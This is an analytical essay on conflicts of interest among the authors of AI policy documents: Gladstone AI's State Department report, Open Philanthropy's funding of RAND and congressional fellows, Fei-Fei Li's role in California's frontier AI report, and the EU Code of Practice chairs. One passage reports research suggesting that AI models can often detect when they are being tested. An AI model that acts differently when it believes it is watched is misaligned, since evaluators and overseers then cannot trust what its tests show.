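A firm has unequal access to information if it learned something from earlier government work, such as a rival's prices or an unpublished plan, that helped it win. Gladstone probably knew the bureau's concerns better than an outside university would, but the rules treat that familiarity as an ordinary advantage. There would be a conflict if officials had shown the firm non-public documents about the award, and nobody has claimed that they did.

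Gladstone best fits the third group, impaired objectivity, which covers firms whose advice under a contract could affect their other business. Harris and colleagues recommend that the government prepare for AI incidents through "education and training", and Gladstone trains government officials. The firm is registered under the code for computer training, and the Harris brothers were running AI courses for senior defence officials a year before ChatGPT came out. TIME mentioned the overlap in parentheses.

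If the award had been a contract, the official in charge could have asked someone else to review the chapter on training, barred Gladstone for a few years from selling the courses it recommended, or decided that the problem was too small to act on. The last choice would have been defensible, because training is one of sixteen actions in the executive summary and the authors do not say that the government should buy it from them. The rest of the plan would have cost much more and done little for Gladstone directly, although a government that took AI risk more seriously would presumably want more briefings about it.

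The firm's later federal income is modest. Sweetspot's *GLADSTONE.AI, INC*, a contractor directory entry, lists three awards totaling $1,286,000, with the Air Force as the main customer. The largest award in these records is a June 2025 contract for using AI in flight tests. It has a ceiling of $5 million, of which the Air Force had committed $570,000, according to Federal Compass' *Air Force Award*, and Gladstone made the only offer. HigherGov's *FA930125D0005* records that the Air Force competed the contract under simplified procedures. Flight testing has no obvious connection with the 2024 report. But Federal Compass describes most of the firm's Air Force work as education and training, so the firm did have a business interest, though these records cannot show whether the report brought in any customers.

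The rules on conflicts of interest in federal contracts have been changing. In December 2022, a month after the bureau's competition closed, Congress passed an act that required clearer definitions and examples of organisational conflicts. The officials who maintain the contracting regulation did not propose new text until January 2025. That April, President Trump ordered them to cut the whole regulation back to provisions required by law or needed for sound purchasing, and agencies later began to adopt shorter interim text ahead of formal rule-making. The 2022 act's requirements apply whatever wording the regulators adopt. A firm in Gladstone's position would still face the impaired-objectivity test today if the agency used a contract.

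### Two hundred conversations and a handful of estimates

Gladstone AI says it talked to more than two hundred people in the US, British and Canadian governments, cloud companies, AI safety organisations and the leading AI labs. The executive summary lists these categories but doesn't name the people or give the proportion from each. Jeremie Harris told GZERO Media, when asked how he chose whom to interview, that the firm already knew the field's main contributors and had spoken to many of them. He said it had sought out people sceptical of AI risk as well as worried researchers.

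This is a normal way to gather expert opinion, and it can reveal things that no public document contains. Some lab employees told the authors that they distrusted the incentives driving their own executives, which they might never have said in a formal survey. But a reader cannot tell how many of the two hundred were sceptics, or what the authors did with their objections.

The most quoted numbers came from a much smaller group. The authors asked some of their technical contacts how likely it was that AI would lead to "global and irreversible effects" during 2024. Their answers ranged from 4% to 20%. Krietzberg reported that Edouard Harris later wrote on X that he and his colleagues had asked only "5-10" people. He added that the 20% was something of an outlier and that people working on the most advanced systems gave higher numbers in every case.

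Critics called the exercise unscientific. Aidan Gomez, who runs the AI company Cohere, declined to comment to VentureBeat but pointed to a post on X that he said summed up his view. Someone replied to the post that a Twitter poll would give more representative data. The criticism of the numbers is fair. With five to ten answers, one unusual person can set the top of the range. Gladstone had picked the respondents through its own contacts, who are unlikely to include people who left a lab because they thought the danger was exaggerated, or who never worried about it. "Global and irreversible effects" could mean human extinction or a permanent change in the world economy, so two respondents could give the same number while imagining different events.

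Gladstone warned that the estimates were informal and probably biased. The year 2024 ended without such an event, but that did not refute them, since a 20% estimate implies an 80% chance that nothing of the kind will happen. The estimates show that a few people inside the labs were worried enough to give a figure far above zero, which is worth knowing but can't support a law.

Most of the policy argument depends on three claims rather than on the poll: labs are racing to build systems that may be uncontrollable, nobody yet knows how to make such systems safe, and the damage could be permanent. The authors conceded, as Krietzberg noted, that there is no direct evidence that a future human-level AI would behave dangerously, or that it would behave safely. They relied on theory and on experiments with weaker systems.

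They also relied heavily on the companies. Of the fourteen references in the executive summary, eleven are statements by AI companies and their leaders or news coverage of them. Two more are to an earlier document that Gladstone prepared, and the last is an academic paper. The full report is much longer, so this count covers only part of its evidence. They accused the companies of neglecting safety, so it is awkward that they relied on the same companies' claims about how soon human-level AI will arrive. They did warn that the companies might have reasons to exaggerate what they could soon build.

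The critics had interests too. William Falcon, who called the extinction claim silly, runs a company built on open-source AI software, and the report called for restrictions on open models. Gomez's company trains large models and could have faced licensing. Praise from Control AI, a non-profit that campaigns for rules on advanced AI, was just as predictable. David Bader, a data scientist at the New Jersey Institute of Technology with no obvious stake, told Krietzberg that the report contained a lot of hype but also described real threats, and he liked several of its proposals.

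### Belief

One charge against the authors was that they were existential-risk advocates before the State Department hired them. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher, pointed out that Edouard Harris had written about the "paperclip maximizer" on LessWrong, an online forum where people have long discussed the danger of superintelligent AI. Harris called this thought experiment, in which an AI told to make paperclips turns everything on Earth into them, "a very deep and interesting question".

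That remark is weak evidence, because many philosophers find the paperclip problem interesting without expecting it to happen. The brothers' own account is much better evidence. They say they gave up their company, about two years before the bureau advertised its award, because they thought AI had become dangerous. In January 2024, before Gladstone had delivered the report, its chief executive, Beall, wrote on X that safeguards were needed before "we get an AI 9/11".

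All three authors therefore had an intellectual commitment. The National Academies might have added a sceptic to a panel, but the bureau had no panel because it had hired a firm, which had recruited people who shared its founders' concerns. FACA does not normally apply to a firm writing a report under an award.

Jeremie Harris told VentureBeat that the State Department had asked Gladstone to be "a neutral source of expert technical analysis". The authors may have been neutral in the sense that nobody paid them to reach a particular conclusion, but they already had a view when they began, and that view had brought them to the bureau.

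How much this damages the report depends on whether a reader wants its forecast or its policy advice. The authors were partly right early on, telling officials that language models would improve fast when few people in government were paying attention. Steve Bunnell, a former adviser at the Department of Homeland Security, said in a Gladstone AI press release that the firm had prepared the department for generative AI well before ChatGPT. But an accurate forecast of the pace of progress doesn't mean the authors were right about licensing. A second team with a different starting point might have accepted the forecast and still rejected the ban on large training runs.

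### Money

The other charge was about who stood to gain. On the day Gladstone published the report, Beall launched Americans for AI Safety, which he said was, to his knowledge, the first AI safety super PAC. A super PAC is a US campaign group that may raise unlimited sums if it does not coordinate its spending with candidates. Beall, who founded the group with the Republican consultant Brendan Steinhauser, wanted Congress to pass AI safety legislation by the end of 2024. The group had "initial investments" and planned to raise millions of dollars, but it did not tell TIME who had promised the money.

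Beall had already left Gladstone by then. Krietzberg wrote that Beall left on the day of publication, but Krietzberg's source, VentureBeat, said only that he had left recently and that the launch was that day. Beall was still chief executive in January, and his name is on the version Gladstone delivered two weeks before the launch.

Jeremie Harris replied that Gladstone had taken no outside funding and was not affiliated with any organisation that had a vested interest in its findings. He said that Beall ran the committee entirely independently and that Gladstone had no say in when it launched. The claim about the launch is plausible because Beall, as a co-author, would have known the report's publication date and could have timed the launch on his own to benefit from the news coverage. Beall himself linked the report to the committee's work when he told VentureBeat that Gladstone had done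 "a great service" but that "now, the real work begins".

The reply does not address when Beall began planning the super PAC. It had money on its first day, so it must have taken some weeks to prepare, and Beall was probably planning it while he was still working on the report or very soon afterwards. If a future donor had talked to him before he finished writing, he would have had a private interest in pleasing that donor. None of the critics quoted at the time produced evidence of such a conversation. The bureau could have found out by asking authors about the jobs they were planning as well as those they held, as ethics officials routinely ask civil servants.

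Gladstone's claim to have no outside funding is also weaker evidence of its independence than it first appears. A firm with no investors or foundation grants depends on its clients' fees, and Gladstone's clients were government agencies. By its own account it was independent of the AI industry and of philanthropic funders, but it depended on the kind of officials who had commissioned the report. The brothers did have industry connections. They had friends at OpenAI and had been through Y Combinator, a start-up programme, while Sam Altman, later the head of OpenAI, was running it. They cited this background as proof that they wished the industry well. It is hard to argue that the industry had captured them, since they wanted to ban its largest projects.

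Greg Allen, who directs an AI centre at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, told TIME that the government was "extremely unlikely" to adopt the training ban, and it has not done so. The bureau stayed interested in AI and offered $2 million for projects to protect AI research from theft and attack. The call for projects, the U.S. Department of State's *Increasing Cyber and Physical Security of Global Artificial Intelligence Research and Development*, closed at the end of May 2024. Gladstone had warned that rivals could steal American models, but the bureau could easily have reached that conclusion on its own.

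### Philanthropic money in Washington

Much of the suspicion came from a dispute that began the previous autumn. VentureBeat first interviewed Beall in January 2024 for an article about a "web" of effective altruists in Washington's AI security circles. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources, and many of its members consider an AI catastrophe one of the most pressing problems.

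In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was paying for AI specialists to work in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. The money went through another non-profit, the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which recruits and trains the fellows and covers their salaries. Open Philanthropy distributes the fortune of Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. Critics objected that one billionaire couple was paying people who helped to write the rules. They also said that the fellows would draw Congress's attention towards speculative disasters and away from harms such as discrimination.

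Some critics also made a more ordinary financial charge, that the fellows were serving the big labs, whether they knew it or not. Licensing rules for advanced AI might protect those labs from smaller competitors. Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and Open Philanthropy's co-founder Holden Karnofsky had joined OpenAI's board. Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic, whose president, Daniela Amodei, is married to Karnofsky.

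Horizon's defenders replied that the host offices choose the fellows and direct their work, and that Congress had very few staff who understood the technology. Outside bodies had paid for congressional science fellows for decades. That December, Politico found that Microsoft, OpenAI, Google and other technology companies were funding another group of AI fellows, whom the American Association for the Advancement of Science had placed in Congress. Few offices could afford to hire an equivalent expert themselves, so a legislator who wanted expert help could easily end up with someone paid by an AI company or by a foundation worried about AI companies.

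The second target was RAND, a large research institute that does much of its work for the US government. Politico reported in December 2023 that Open Philanthropy had given RAND more than $15 million that year for work on subjects including AI and biosecurity. RAND's staff had also helped officials with President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, particularly with the requirement that developers of the most powerful models report their safety tests to the government. RAND's president, Jason Matheny, had served on the NSCAI. RAND answered that it advises any policymaker who asks and that funders do not decide its conclusions.

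In RAND's case, unlike Gladstone's, both the money and the influence on the text are documented. But Matheny had worried about catastrophic risks long before the 2023 grants, and Open Philanthropy probably chose RAND partly for that reason. A foundation that funds people who already agree with it doesn't need to tell them what to write. Its choice of grantees still determines which opinions have full-time staff behind them, and disclosing each grant does little to change that. Critics later said much the same of experts on international AI panels.

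The dispute had some practical effects. In December 2023, leaders of the House Science Committee from both parties wrote to the National Institute of Standards and Technology, questioning how it would choose outside groups to fund for AI safety research. That month Matheny also gave up his seat on the trust that helps choose Anthropic's board, to avoid conflicts with RAND's policy work. He stayed at RAND, which kept its grants. President Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office in January 2025, ending the reporting rule at issue in the dispute.

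Karnofsky went to work for Anthropic in early 2025. People who had always suspected the foundation of being close to the company took this as confirmation, but it is also what one would expect of someone who had spent a decade worrying about AI and wanted to influence a company that builds it. Beall moved to the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, and testified before the House committee on competition with China in June 2025. That August, investors and technology executives, including the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, launched a super PAC with more than $100 million to oppose strict AI rules, which made the sums in Beall's first venture look small.

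## 2024–2025: Governor Newsom's appointees in California

On 29 September 2024, California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required companies to test their most expensive AI models for the ability to cause catastrophes. The same day, he asked three scholars to help the state work out better rules. One was Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who had publicly opposed the bill. Sixteen days earlier, her start-up World Labs had announced $230 million in funding. One of its main investors was Andreessen Horowitz, a venture firm that had campaigned against the bill.

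### The veto and the invitation

SB 1047 covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required developers to send their safety plans to the state attorney general and to be able to turn off any model they directly controlled, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). The attorney general could have held them liable if such a model caused harm. Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill, while Anthropic and Elon Musk cautiously supported it, as Axios reported in *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024).

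In his *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill singled out models by their cost, when a small, specialised model could be just as dangerous, and that it would impose strict standards on a large model even when people used it for simple tasks. He agreed with the bill's author, Democratic state senator Scott Wiener, that California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting. But he wanted any law to rest on an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems, meaning evidence about how their abilities and risks are changing.

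He gave that task to Li, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Jennifer Tour Chayes. Li co-directs Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI. Cuéllar, a former justice of the California Supreme Court, is president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a foreign-policy think tank. Chayes is dean of computing at the University of California, Berkeley, and ran research laboratories at Microsoft before moving there in 2020.

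Newsom created the group through a press release, *Governor Newsom announces new initiatives to advance safe and responsible AI* (California Governor's Office, 2024), rather than by statute or executive order. The release does not mention pay, a term of office or a check for conflicts of interest. The leaders he appointed were already his partners. Stanford and Berkeley had been working with the state under an order on AI that he signed in 2023, and both Li and Chayes described the new job as a continuation of that partnership.

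### Twenty-three authors from three institutions

In December 2024 the co-leads of the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models set out their plans in *Update from the Co-Leads of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2024). They promised a draft in the first quarter of 2025, written with help from scholars at their own institutions, and a final report by the summer. Between the two, they planned to invite feedback, possibly through workshops as well as written comments. They met both deadlines. When they later described the feedback, they mentioned a public form and expert review but no workshops.

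*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) lists 23 authors: the three leaders, two lead writers (Rishi Bommasani of Stanford and Scott Singer of Carnegie), five senior advisers and a writing and editing group of thirteen. Fourteen were at Stanford, five at Berkeley and four at Carnegie, one of whom was also at Harvard. Two of the Stanford writers, Bommasani and Anka Reuel, were helping to draft the EU's Code of Practice at the same time.

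Newsom chose three people, and their institutions supplied the other twenty. None of the 23 is listed with an AI company affiliation, whereas executives of Amazon, Oracle, Microsoft and Google sat on the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI). But a dozen politicians and two departments with different aims chose the NSCAI's members. In California, an academic who was not already close to one of the three leaders had little chance of becoming an author.

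The authors thank no funder in their acknowledgements and do not say whether anyone received a fee. Their employers probably paid for most of their time. The project was close to the research and policy work that Stanford's and Berkeley's AI institutes already do.

The report has no declaration of interests alongside its list of names. It gives affiliations "for identification purposes only", and lists Li's as Stanford University. Newsom's staff also used only her Stanford titles when they announced the group in September, the draft in March and the final report in June. None of these documents mentioned that she ran an AI company.

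### World Labs and the campaign against the bill

World Labs builds AI models of three-dimensional space. The press first reported its existence in May 2024, according to Silicon UK's *Pioneering Researcher Raises $230m For ‘Spatial’ AI Start-Up*. That August, Li (2024) argued against SB 1047 in a Fortune article, *‘The Godmother of AI’ says California’s well-intended AI bill will harm...*. She wrote that the bill would hold a model's original developer liable for misuse that nobody could have predicted. She also argued that its shutdown requirement would scare programmers away from open models, which anyone can download and adapt, and that students and university researchers would suffer most. She offered to work with Wiener on a better law.

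The article was influential. Eight members of Congress urged Newsom to veto the bill, and Fortune (2024) reported that they and Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, had sided with Li. In *With Newsom's Veto, Big Tech Beats Democracy*, the journalist Garrison Lovely complained that neither Fortune nor the members of Congress had mentioned her start-up, World Labs, or its backing from Andreessen Horowitz. The author note on her article called her a computer scientist and did not mention the company.

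Andreessen Horowitz (2024) had written to Wiener four days before Li's article appeared, saying that it managed investments in nearly a hundred AI developers and that the bill would drive such companies out of California. The firm and the start-up programme Y Combinator also each organised a letter of opposition with more than a hundred signatures, according to Reason's *California Lawmakers Face Backlash Over Doomsday-Driven AI Bill*.

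Fei-Fei Li's company, World Labs, announced its funding on 13 September. Andreessen Horowitz, New Enterprise Associates and Radical Ventures led the investment, and Nvidia, AMD and Intel also took part, as Reuters reported in *'AI godmother' Fei-Fei Li raises $230 million to launch AI startup* (2024). Verdict named Martin Casado, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, among the lead investors. Casado had opposed SB 1047, the bill that Li's group was supposed to improve on, and was "a particularly forceful voice" among the venture capitalists against it, according to Brice (2024) in *A16z’s Martin Casado says he doesn’t want to drive the AI regulation conversation anymore*.

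SB 1047 probably posed little threat to World Labs at first, because the company would have had to spend nearly half of its announced funding on training one model to reach the $100 million threshold. Andreessen Horowitz argued that rising training costs would soon bring many start-ups within the bill, and that the text at the time also covered modified copies of large models, regardless of how much the modification cost. Li therefore had an interest both in her company's future and in keeping the goodwill of her investors, which any founder needs when she next raises money. There is no public evidence that Casado or his firm asked her to say anything.

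Li also had reasons for her opinion that were unrelated to World Labs. She had long asked for more public money for university research, and much of her article is about universities. The AI entrepreneur Andrew Ng and the Berkeley professor Ion Stoica also opposed the bill. By August 2024, Li had an intellectual commitment as well as a financial interest, and selling her shares would have removed only the financial interest.

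Under the National Academies' rules, Li's post at World Labs might have required a publicly announced exception, although her defenders could have argued that a report of general principles would not affect the company "directly and predictably". For balance, the Academies might also have added a supporter of SB 1047, such as Geoffrey Hinton or Yoshua Bengio, both computer scientists. Newsom asked neither to be a co-leader, although Bengio later reviewed the draft.

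### Who objected

The conflict was public from the first day. Fortune's (2024) report on the veto named Li as the leader of the new group and mentioned both the $230 million and her vocal opposition to SB 1047. The people with the most reason to object focused on the veto instead. *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, published by the Office of Senator Scott Wiener, collected statements from Wiener and the three organisations that had sponsored the bill, and none of them criticised Li, Cuéllar or Chayes. Teri Olle of Economic Security California Action, one of the sponsors, blamed the veto on the influence of the "deep pocketed tech industry". Wiener complained that Newsom's office had not offered its ideas while there was time to amend the bill, but said he looked forward to engaging with the working group.

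Wiener had good reason to be polite, since he wanted to pass another bill the following year and would need the group to support it, or at least not oppose it. Lovely's complaint was the closest to a charge of conflict of interest, but it concerned Li's article rather than her appointment. Neither Wiener nor the sponsors made a formal allegation against her in those statements.

Opponents of SB 1047 had made a similar charge against Dan Hendrycks. He runs the Center for AI Safety, whose political arm sponsored the bill, and had co-founded a company that tests AI systems for security flaws. They said he would profit if the law required tests. He gave up about $20 million in equity, according to Astral Codex Ten, a blog whose author supported the bill. Li remained chief executive of World Labs. No rule required either of them to sell, though one might have expected a stricter standard for Li,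 who was advising a governor, than for Hendrycks, who was lobbying.

### What California law required

California's conflict-of-interest law, the Political Reform Act of 1974, requires many state officials to file a public statement of their financial interests. In this respect it is tougher than the federal rules that applied to the NSCAI, under which Eric Schmidt's form stayed secret. The Act also bars officials from taking part in government decisions that would affect those interests.

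California's Political Reform Act probably did not require members of Newsom's group to file financial disclosures. The Act exempts unpaid members of purely advisory bodies from the ordinary duty to file. The state's ethics commission treats a committee as more than advisory if it can make, force or block a decision, or if officials have adopted its recommendations over a long period with few changes. A group that wrote one report could not meet any of these conditions. The Act might have applied to Fei-Fei Li if the state had hired her as a consultant, because it covers some consultants.

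California's open-meetings law for state bodies covers commissions created by statute or executive order. Newsom set up this group through a press release, so it could probably meet in private. If he had appointed the same three people by executive order, the open-meetings law would have applied, though financial disclosure rules might not have. Journalists could still request the emails of the Berkeley authors, who work for a public university, but not emails held only by Stanford or Carnegie, which are private.

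### The draft and the comments

Before the leaders published their draft on 18 March 2025, 24 outside experts reviewed it. Ten of them were at Berkeley, so the review was only partly external. The reviewers came from both sides of the earlier dispute over SB 1047. Bengio had supported the bill and Stoica had argued against it, as SiliconANGLE noted in *Report co-authored by Fei-Fei Li stresses need for AI regulations* (2025). Stoica also co-founded the data company Databricks, whose venture arm had invested in World Labs, according to Foley & Lardner's *Foley Represents NEA as Co-Lead Investor in Funding for AI Startup*, so his company had a small stake in the business of one of the people whose work he was reviewing. The leaders listed him only under his Berkeley posts.

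The public had three weeks to comment, until 8 April. The group received more than sixty submissions, and academia, industry and non-profit organisations each sent at least a quarter of them. In *As Trump moves to decimate state AI laws* (2025), the California Governor's Office later praised the "robust public participation". Sixty submissions is not many for a state of 39 million people, though few members of the public could have commented usefully on model thresholds.

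The leaders had promised not to publish individual responses or name the respondents, so they summarised the criticisms by topic. Although some respondents published their own comments, outsiders cannot tell whether Andreessen Horowitz or another of Li's investors commented, or who asked for a particular edit. The authors did list their main changes section by section, which neither the NSCAI nor Gladstone AI had done publicly.

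Some of the changes suited developers. The authors gave more emphasis to starting with a narrow definition of the incidents that companies must report, and acknowledged that mandatory disclosure might violate the constitutional right to free speech. They also strengthened their criticism of rules that select models only by training compute, the amount of calculation used to train them.

Other changes made the report more alarming. Since the draft, OpenAI had said that its models were close to being able to help novices create known biological threats, and Anthropic had added safeguards to its Claude Opus 4 model because it could not rule out that they were needed. The final report described both, along with research suggesting that models can often detect when someone is testing them. It also added material on models that companies use internally and on whistleblowers who are not employees.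 It still called the overall evidence on the most extreme risks inconclusive.

Several commenters objected to the historical chapter, which describes how tobacco and oil companies hid what they knew about the harm their products did. The commenters pointed out that AI companies already publish safety reports voluntarily. The authors kept the comparison but wrote that they did not mean to suggest AI companies had the same motives. An author who wanted to please AI investors would probably not have chosen these examples.

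### Comparing the advice with what investors wanted

The best way to test whether Li's ties affected the report is to compare its recommendations with the demands of her investor, Andreessen Horowitz. The firm set out those demands in a letter opposing a version of SB 1047 that legislators later softened. Among other changes, they dropped the planned Frontier Model Division and gave its job to a board within an existing agency, according to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*. The table also includes SB 53, the narrower law that Newsom signed a year after vetoing SB 1047.

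| Issue | SB 1047 as passed | Andreessen Horowitz's letter | Working group's final report | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models costing over $100 million to train | The threshold is arbitrary and will catch start-ups | Do not rely on training compute alone, and avoid generic tests of company size | Developers that use very large amounts of compute, with most duties only for those with revenue above $500 million |
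| Safety plans | Written by developers and sent to the attorney general | The standards are vague and the duties costly | More public disclosure of safety practices | Large developers must publish them |
| Outside checks | Yearly audit | Too burdensome without agreed standards | Supports third-party evaluation and legal protection for independent researchers | No compulsory audit |
| Shutdown | Developers must be able to turn off models they control | Opposed | Not among its principles | Not required |
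| Liability | Attorney general can sue over serious harm | Opposed | No new liability among its principles | Fines for breaking the law's own duties |
| Incidents | Report to the attorney general | Not discussed | Compulsory reports by developers, voluntary ones by users | Report to the state's emergency office |
| Whistleblowers | Protected | Not discussed | Favours protection | Protected |

Li's group took positions that an investor in AI start-ups would welcome. It left out the two parts of SB 1047 that Li and Andreessen Horowitz had attacked most directly, liability and the shutdown requirement. It suggested that the state might deal with many harms through existing regulators, and wrote that companies that submit to outside checks could reduce their exposure to lawsuits. It also warned against making companies report the same information to several governments.

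The group contradicted the firm on other points. Andreessen Horowitz argued that the government should regulate AI when companies offer it to consumers, not while they are developing it. Bommasani and colleagues wanted oversight of testing inside the companies, before any release. The firm also claimed that a state law like SB 1047 would be unconstitutional and that existing criminal law already covered the main dangers. The group encouraged California to act and to influence other governments by doing so.

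The group's advice on company size is the clearest evidence against capture by investors. Venture capitalists had repeatedly said that SB 1047 would hurt start-ups, and exempting small companies would have been the obvious remedy. The group advised against generic tests of company size because a small company can build a powerful model, as the Chinese developer DeepSeek had recently shown. It said an exemption might make sense if the purpose of a policy was to encourage start-ups.

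The governor's request and the report's stated scope explain the recommendations better than Li's shares do. Newsom had just rejected SB 1047, so a group he had invited to find an alternative was unlikely to propose the bill's most controversial parts again. The report also states that it does not argue for or against any particular bill. This would explain its silence on liability even if none of its authors had owned shares in an AI company.

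The second is the authors' own earlier research. Bommasani and the senior adviser Percy Liang had helped create the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores AI developers on how much they disclose. The authors relied on its scores throughout their chapter on transparency, for example to show that developers averaged only 15% for disclosing the effects of their models on society. Some of the same Stanford researchers had also proposed the legal protection for independent testers. In a footnote, the authors disclosed that some of them had written an earlier federal recommendation on reporting AI incidents, which their chapter on that subject builds on.

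Other scholars might have emphasised different subjects. Specialists in accident law, for instance, might have spent a chapter on who should pay when a model causes harm. Most public discussion concerned Li's company, but the text was probably affected more by the professional interests of the twenty people chosen solely within the three institutions. Ordinary financial disclosure would not have revealed those interests, although anyone could find them in their publications.

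### Reception, and the law that followed

People on both sides of the SB 1047 dispute liked the draft. Wiener told CalMatters that it struck "a thoughtful balance" and that his office was considering which recommendations to put into his new bill, SB 53. Megan Stokes of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, praised the authors for checking which laws already protected Californians. SiliconANGLE reported that Dean Ball, a researcher at George Mason University who had welcomed the veto, called the draft a "promising step".

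Safety advocates were pleased, with some reservations. Koji Flynn-Do of the Secure AI Project said there was "something for people on both sides". Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who had supported SB 1047, thought the draft was progress but wanted it to name specific rules for companies. Jonathan Mehta Stein, who chaired the California Initiative for Technology and Democracy, a group that works on AI and elections, was the most critical. He said the authors were mainly urging the state to wait and see, and that California should not hold back "because industry is uncomfortable with regulation".

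Stein's complaint about vagueness is fair. People can support a principle such as more transparency and still disagree about the terms of a law requiring it. The authors did not say how large a fine should be or who should impose it, and they deliberately left out of the final report how to enforce whistleblower protections. The praise from both sides is therefore weaker evidence of balance than it seems. But Stein was wrong to expect the report to slow legislation, at least on frontier models.

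When the draft appeared, SB 53 dealt mainly with whistleblowers and a public computing service for researchers. After the final report came out on 17 June 2025, Wiener added requirements to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, both of which the group had supported. Newsom signed the bill on 29 September, exactly a year after his veto. The California Governor's Office (2025) said the law built on the report. Developers of the most advanced models must now disclose their safety protocols and the greatest risks their models pose (Hawaii Tribune-Herald, *California governor signs sweeping AI law*, 2025).

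Legislators departed on two points from the report that Li helped to lead, both times in ways that favored start-ups and their investors. SB 53 uses training compute to decide which developers it covers, but most of its duties apply only to those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, which is a test of company size. World Labs is far below that figure. Wiener also removed a requirement for outside audits before the bill passed, although the group had argued for independent evaluation.

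SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, a year later than SB 1047 would have. That delay probably benefited AI developers more than any statement in the report, and it resulted from Newsom's veto of SB 1047, before the group had started writing.

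## 2024–2026: the EU's unpaid chairs and paid consultants

While helping to write California's report, Rishi Bommasani and Anka Reuel were also two of the thirteen people drafting the EU's Code of Practice. The AI Act requires every developer of general-purpose AI models to document its models and respect copyright. Developers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce "systemic" risks, such as serious harm to public health or security. But the Act only outlines these duties, and a developer that does not sign the Code must show in another way that it is complying. The thirteen therefore had a large say in what companies would have to do, but the Commission did not pay them.

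### Three criteria and a form

The European AI Office's call ran from 30 July to 25 August 2024. Applicants used an online form to say which of four working groups they wanted to lead. The groups covered transparency and copyright, assessing systemic risks, technical ways to reduce those risks, and companies' internal governance. Applicants did not need to live in the EU.

The office then judged them on three criteria:

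1. Expertise in the subject of at least one working group.
2. Ability to do the job, which meant experience of similar work, such as condensing comments from many organisations, and free time every week from September 2024 to April 2025.
3. Independence, which meant having no interest that could bias them and promising to act in the public interest.

Applicants could support the first two criteria with publications, degrees or earlier committee work. For independence, the office asked only for their own declaration of interests. That is normal, since it is hard to prove that one has no interests, but it meant the test depended on how thorough applicants were and how closely officials read the declarations.

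The work was heavy for an unpaid post. The office warned of "intensive working periods", and the chairs were due to finish in April 2025 but delivered the final text in July. A professor whose university counts public service as part of her job could manage this, but most freelancers could not, and a researcher at a non-profit could do it only if her funders were willing to pay for months of work on EU rules. The call included no specific question about who would be paying applicants' wages.

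In *Pivotal moment for EU AI regulation*, an opinion article from August 2024, Kai Zenner, a parliamentary aide who had worked on the AI Act, and Cornelia Kutterer, a consultant, called the future chairs the "de facto pen holders". They thought the chairs' independence would be crucial to the Code's credibility, and expected the choice to be difficult because many of the leading experts on AI safety were outside the EU. Three members of the European Parliament raised concerns about the timing and about the international expertise of the people who would lead the groups, according to Digital Watch's *Academics to shape EU GPAI Code of Practice*.

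### Thirteen names and no declarations

The Commission announced the chairs and vice-chairs on 30 September 2024, the day of the first plenary meeting. IEU Monitoring (2024), a news service on EU affairs, republished the notice with its short biographies.

| Working group | Chairs | Vice-chairs |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency and copyright | Nuria Oliver (ELLIS Alicante, a research foundation); Alexander Peukert (Goethe University Frankfurt) | Rishi Bommasani (Stanford); Céline Castets-Renard (University of Ottawa) |
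| Risk assessment | Matthias Samwald (Medical University of Vienna) | Marta Ziosi (Oxford); Alexander Zacherl (independent, formerly at the UK AI Safety Institute and DeepMind) |
| Technical risk mitigation | Yoshua Bengio (Université de Montréal) | Daniel Privitera (KIRA Center, a Berlin non-profit); Nitarshan Rajkumar (Cambridge, formerly a UK government adviser) |
| Internal governance | Marietje Schaake (Stanford, formerly an MEP) | Markus Anderljung (Center for a New American Security); Anka Reuel (Stanford) |

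None of the biographies mentions a current job at an AI company. Ten of the thirteen were citizens of EU countries, but only Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and Privitera had their main post at an institution in the EU. Three others worked at Stanford.

The working group on mitigation was especially close-knit. Privitera was lead writer of an international report on AI safety that Bengio chaired, and Rajkumar had been a researcher at Mila, the Montreal institute that Bengio founded. People who have worked together can draft quickly, which mattered with a nine-month deadline, but they are also likely to share assumptions. The call had no rule about ties between chairs or about balancing their opinions, as the US National Academies would have required.

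The biographies were not a substitute for declarations either. Anderljung's mentions a fellowship at an American think tank and lists his work for the Centre for the Governance of AI under a past job title from the time of a secondment. It does not make clear that the centre, a British research institute that Open Philanthropy has helped to fund, was still his main employer. His job there was no secret and suggests he knew the subject, but it is the kind of fact a reader would look for in a published declaration.

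The European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) says in its introduction that the AI Office selected the chairs for independence, "including absence of financial interests". Readers had to take that on trust. The Commission had said only that the chairs' declarations of interests "might" be published, and there is no sign that it published them. It does publish the declarations of experts who sit on its formal expert groups, according to *Ethics standards in the EU administration*, a guide from the European Ombudsman, who handles complaints about EU institutions. The AI Office could have done the same with little effort.

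The main critics of the Code complained about the people around the chairs. They did not accuse any of the thirteen chairs themselves of having shares in an AI company or taking money from one.

### What the consultants did

The AI Office hired a consortium of the French consultancy Wavestone, the Italian consultancy Intellera and the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), a Brussels think tank, to support the drafting. The consortium managed stakeholder relations, handled communications and prepared meetings. According to insiders cited in *Coded for Privileged Access*, it also reviewed or summarised participants' written comments before the chairs used them. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying in Brussels, published the investigation in April 2025 with LobbyControl, a German group with similar aims.

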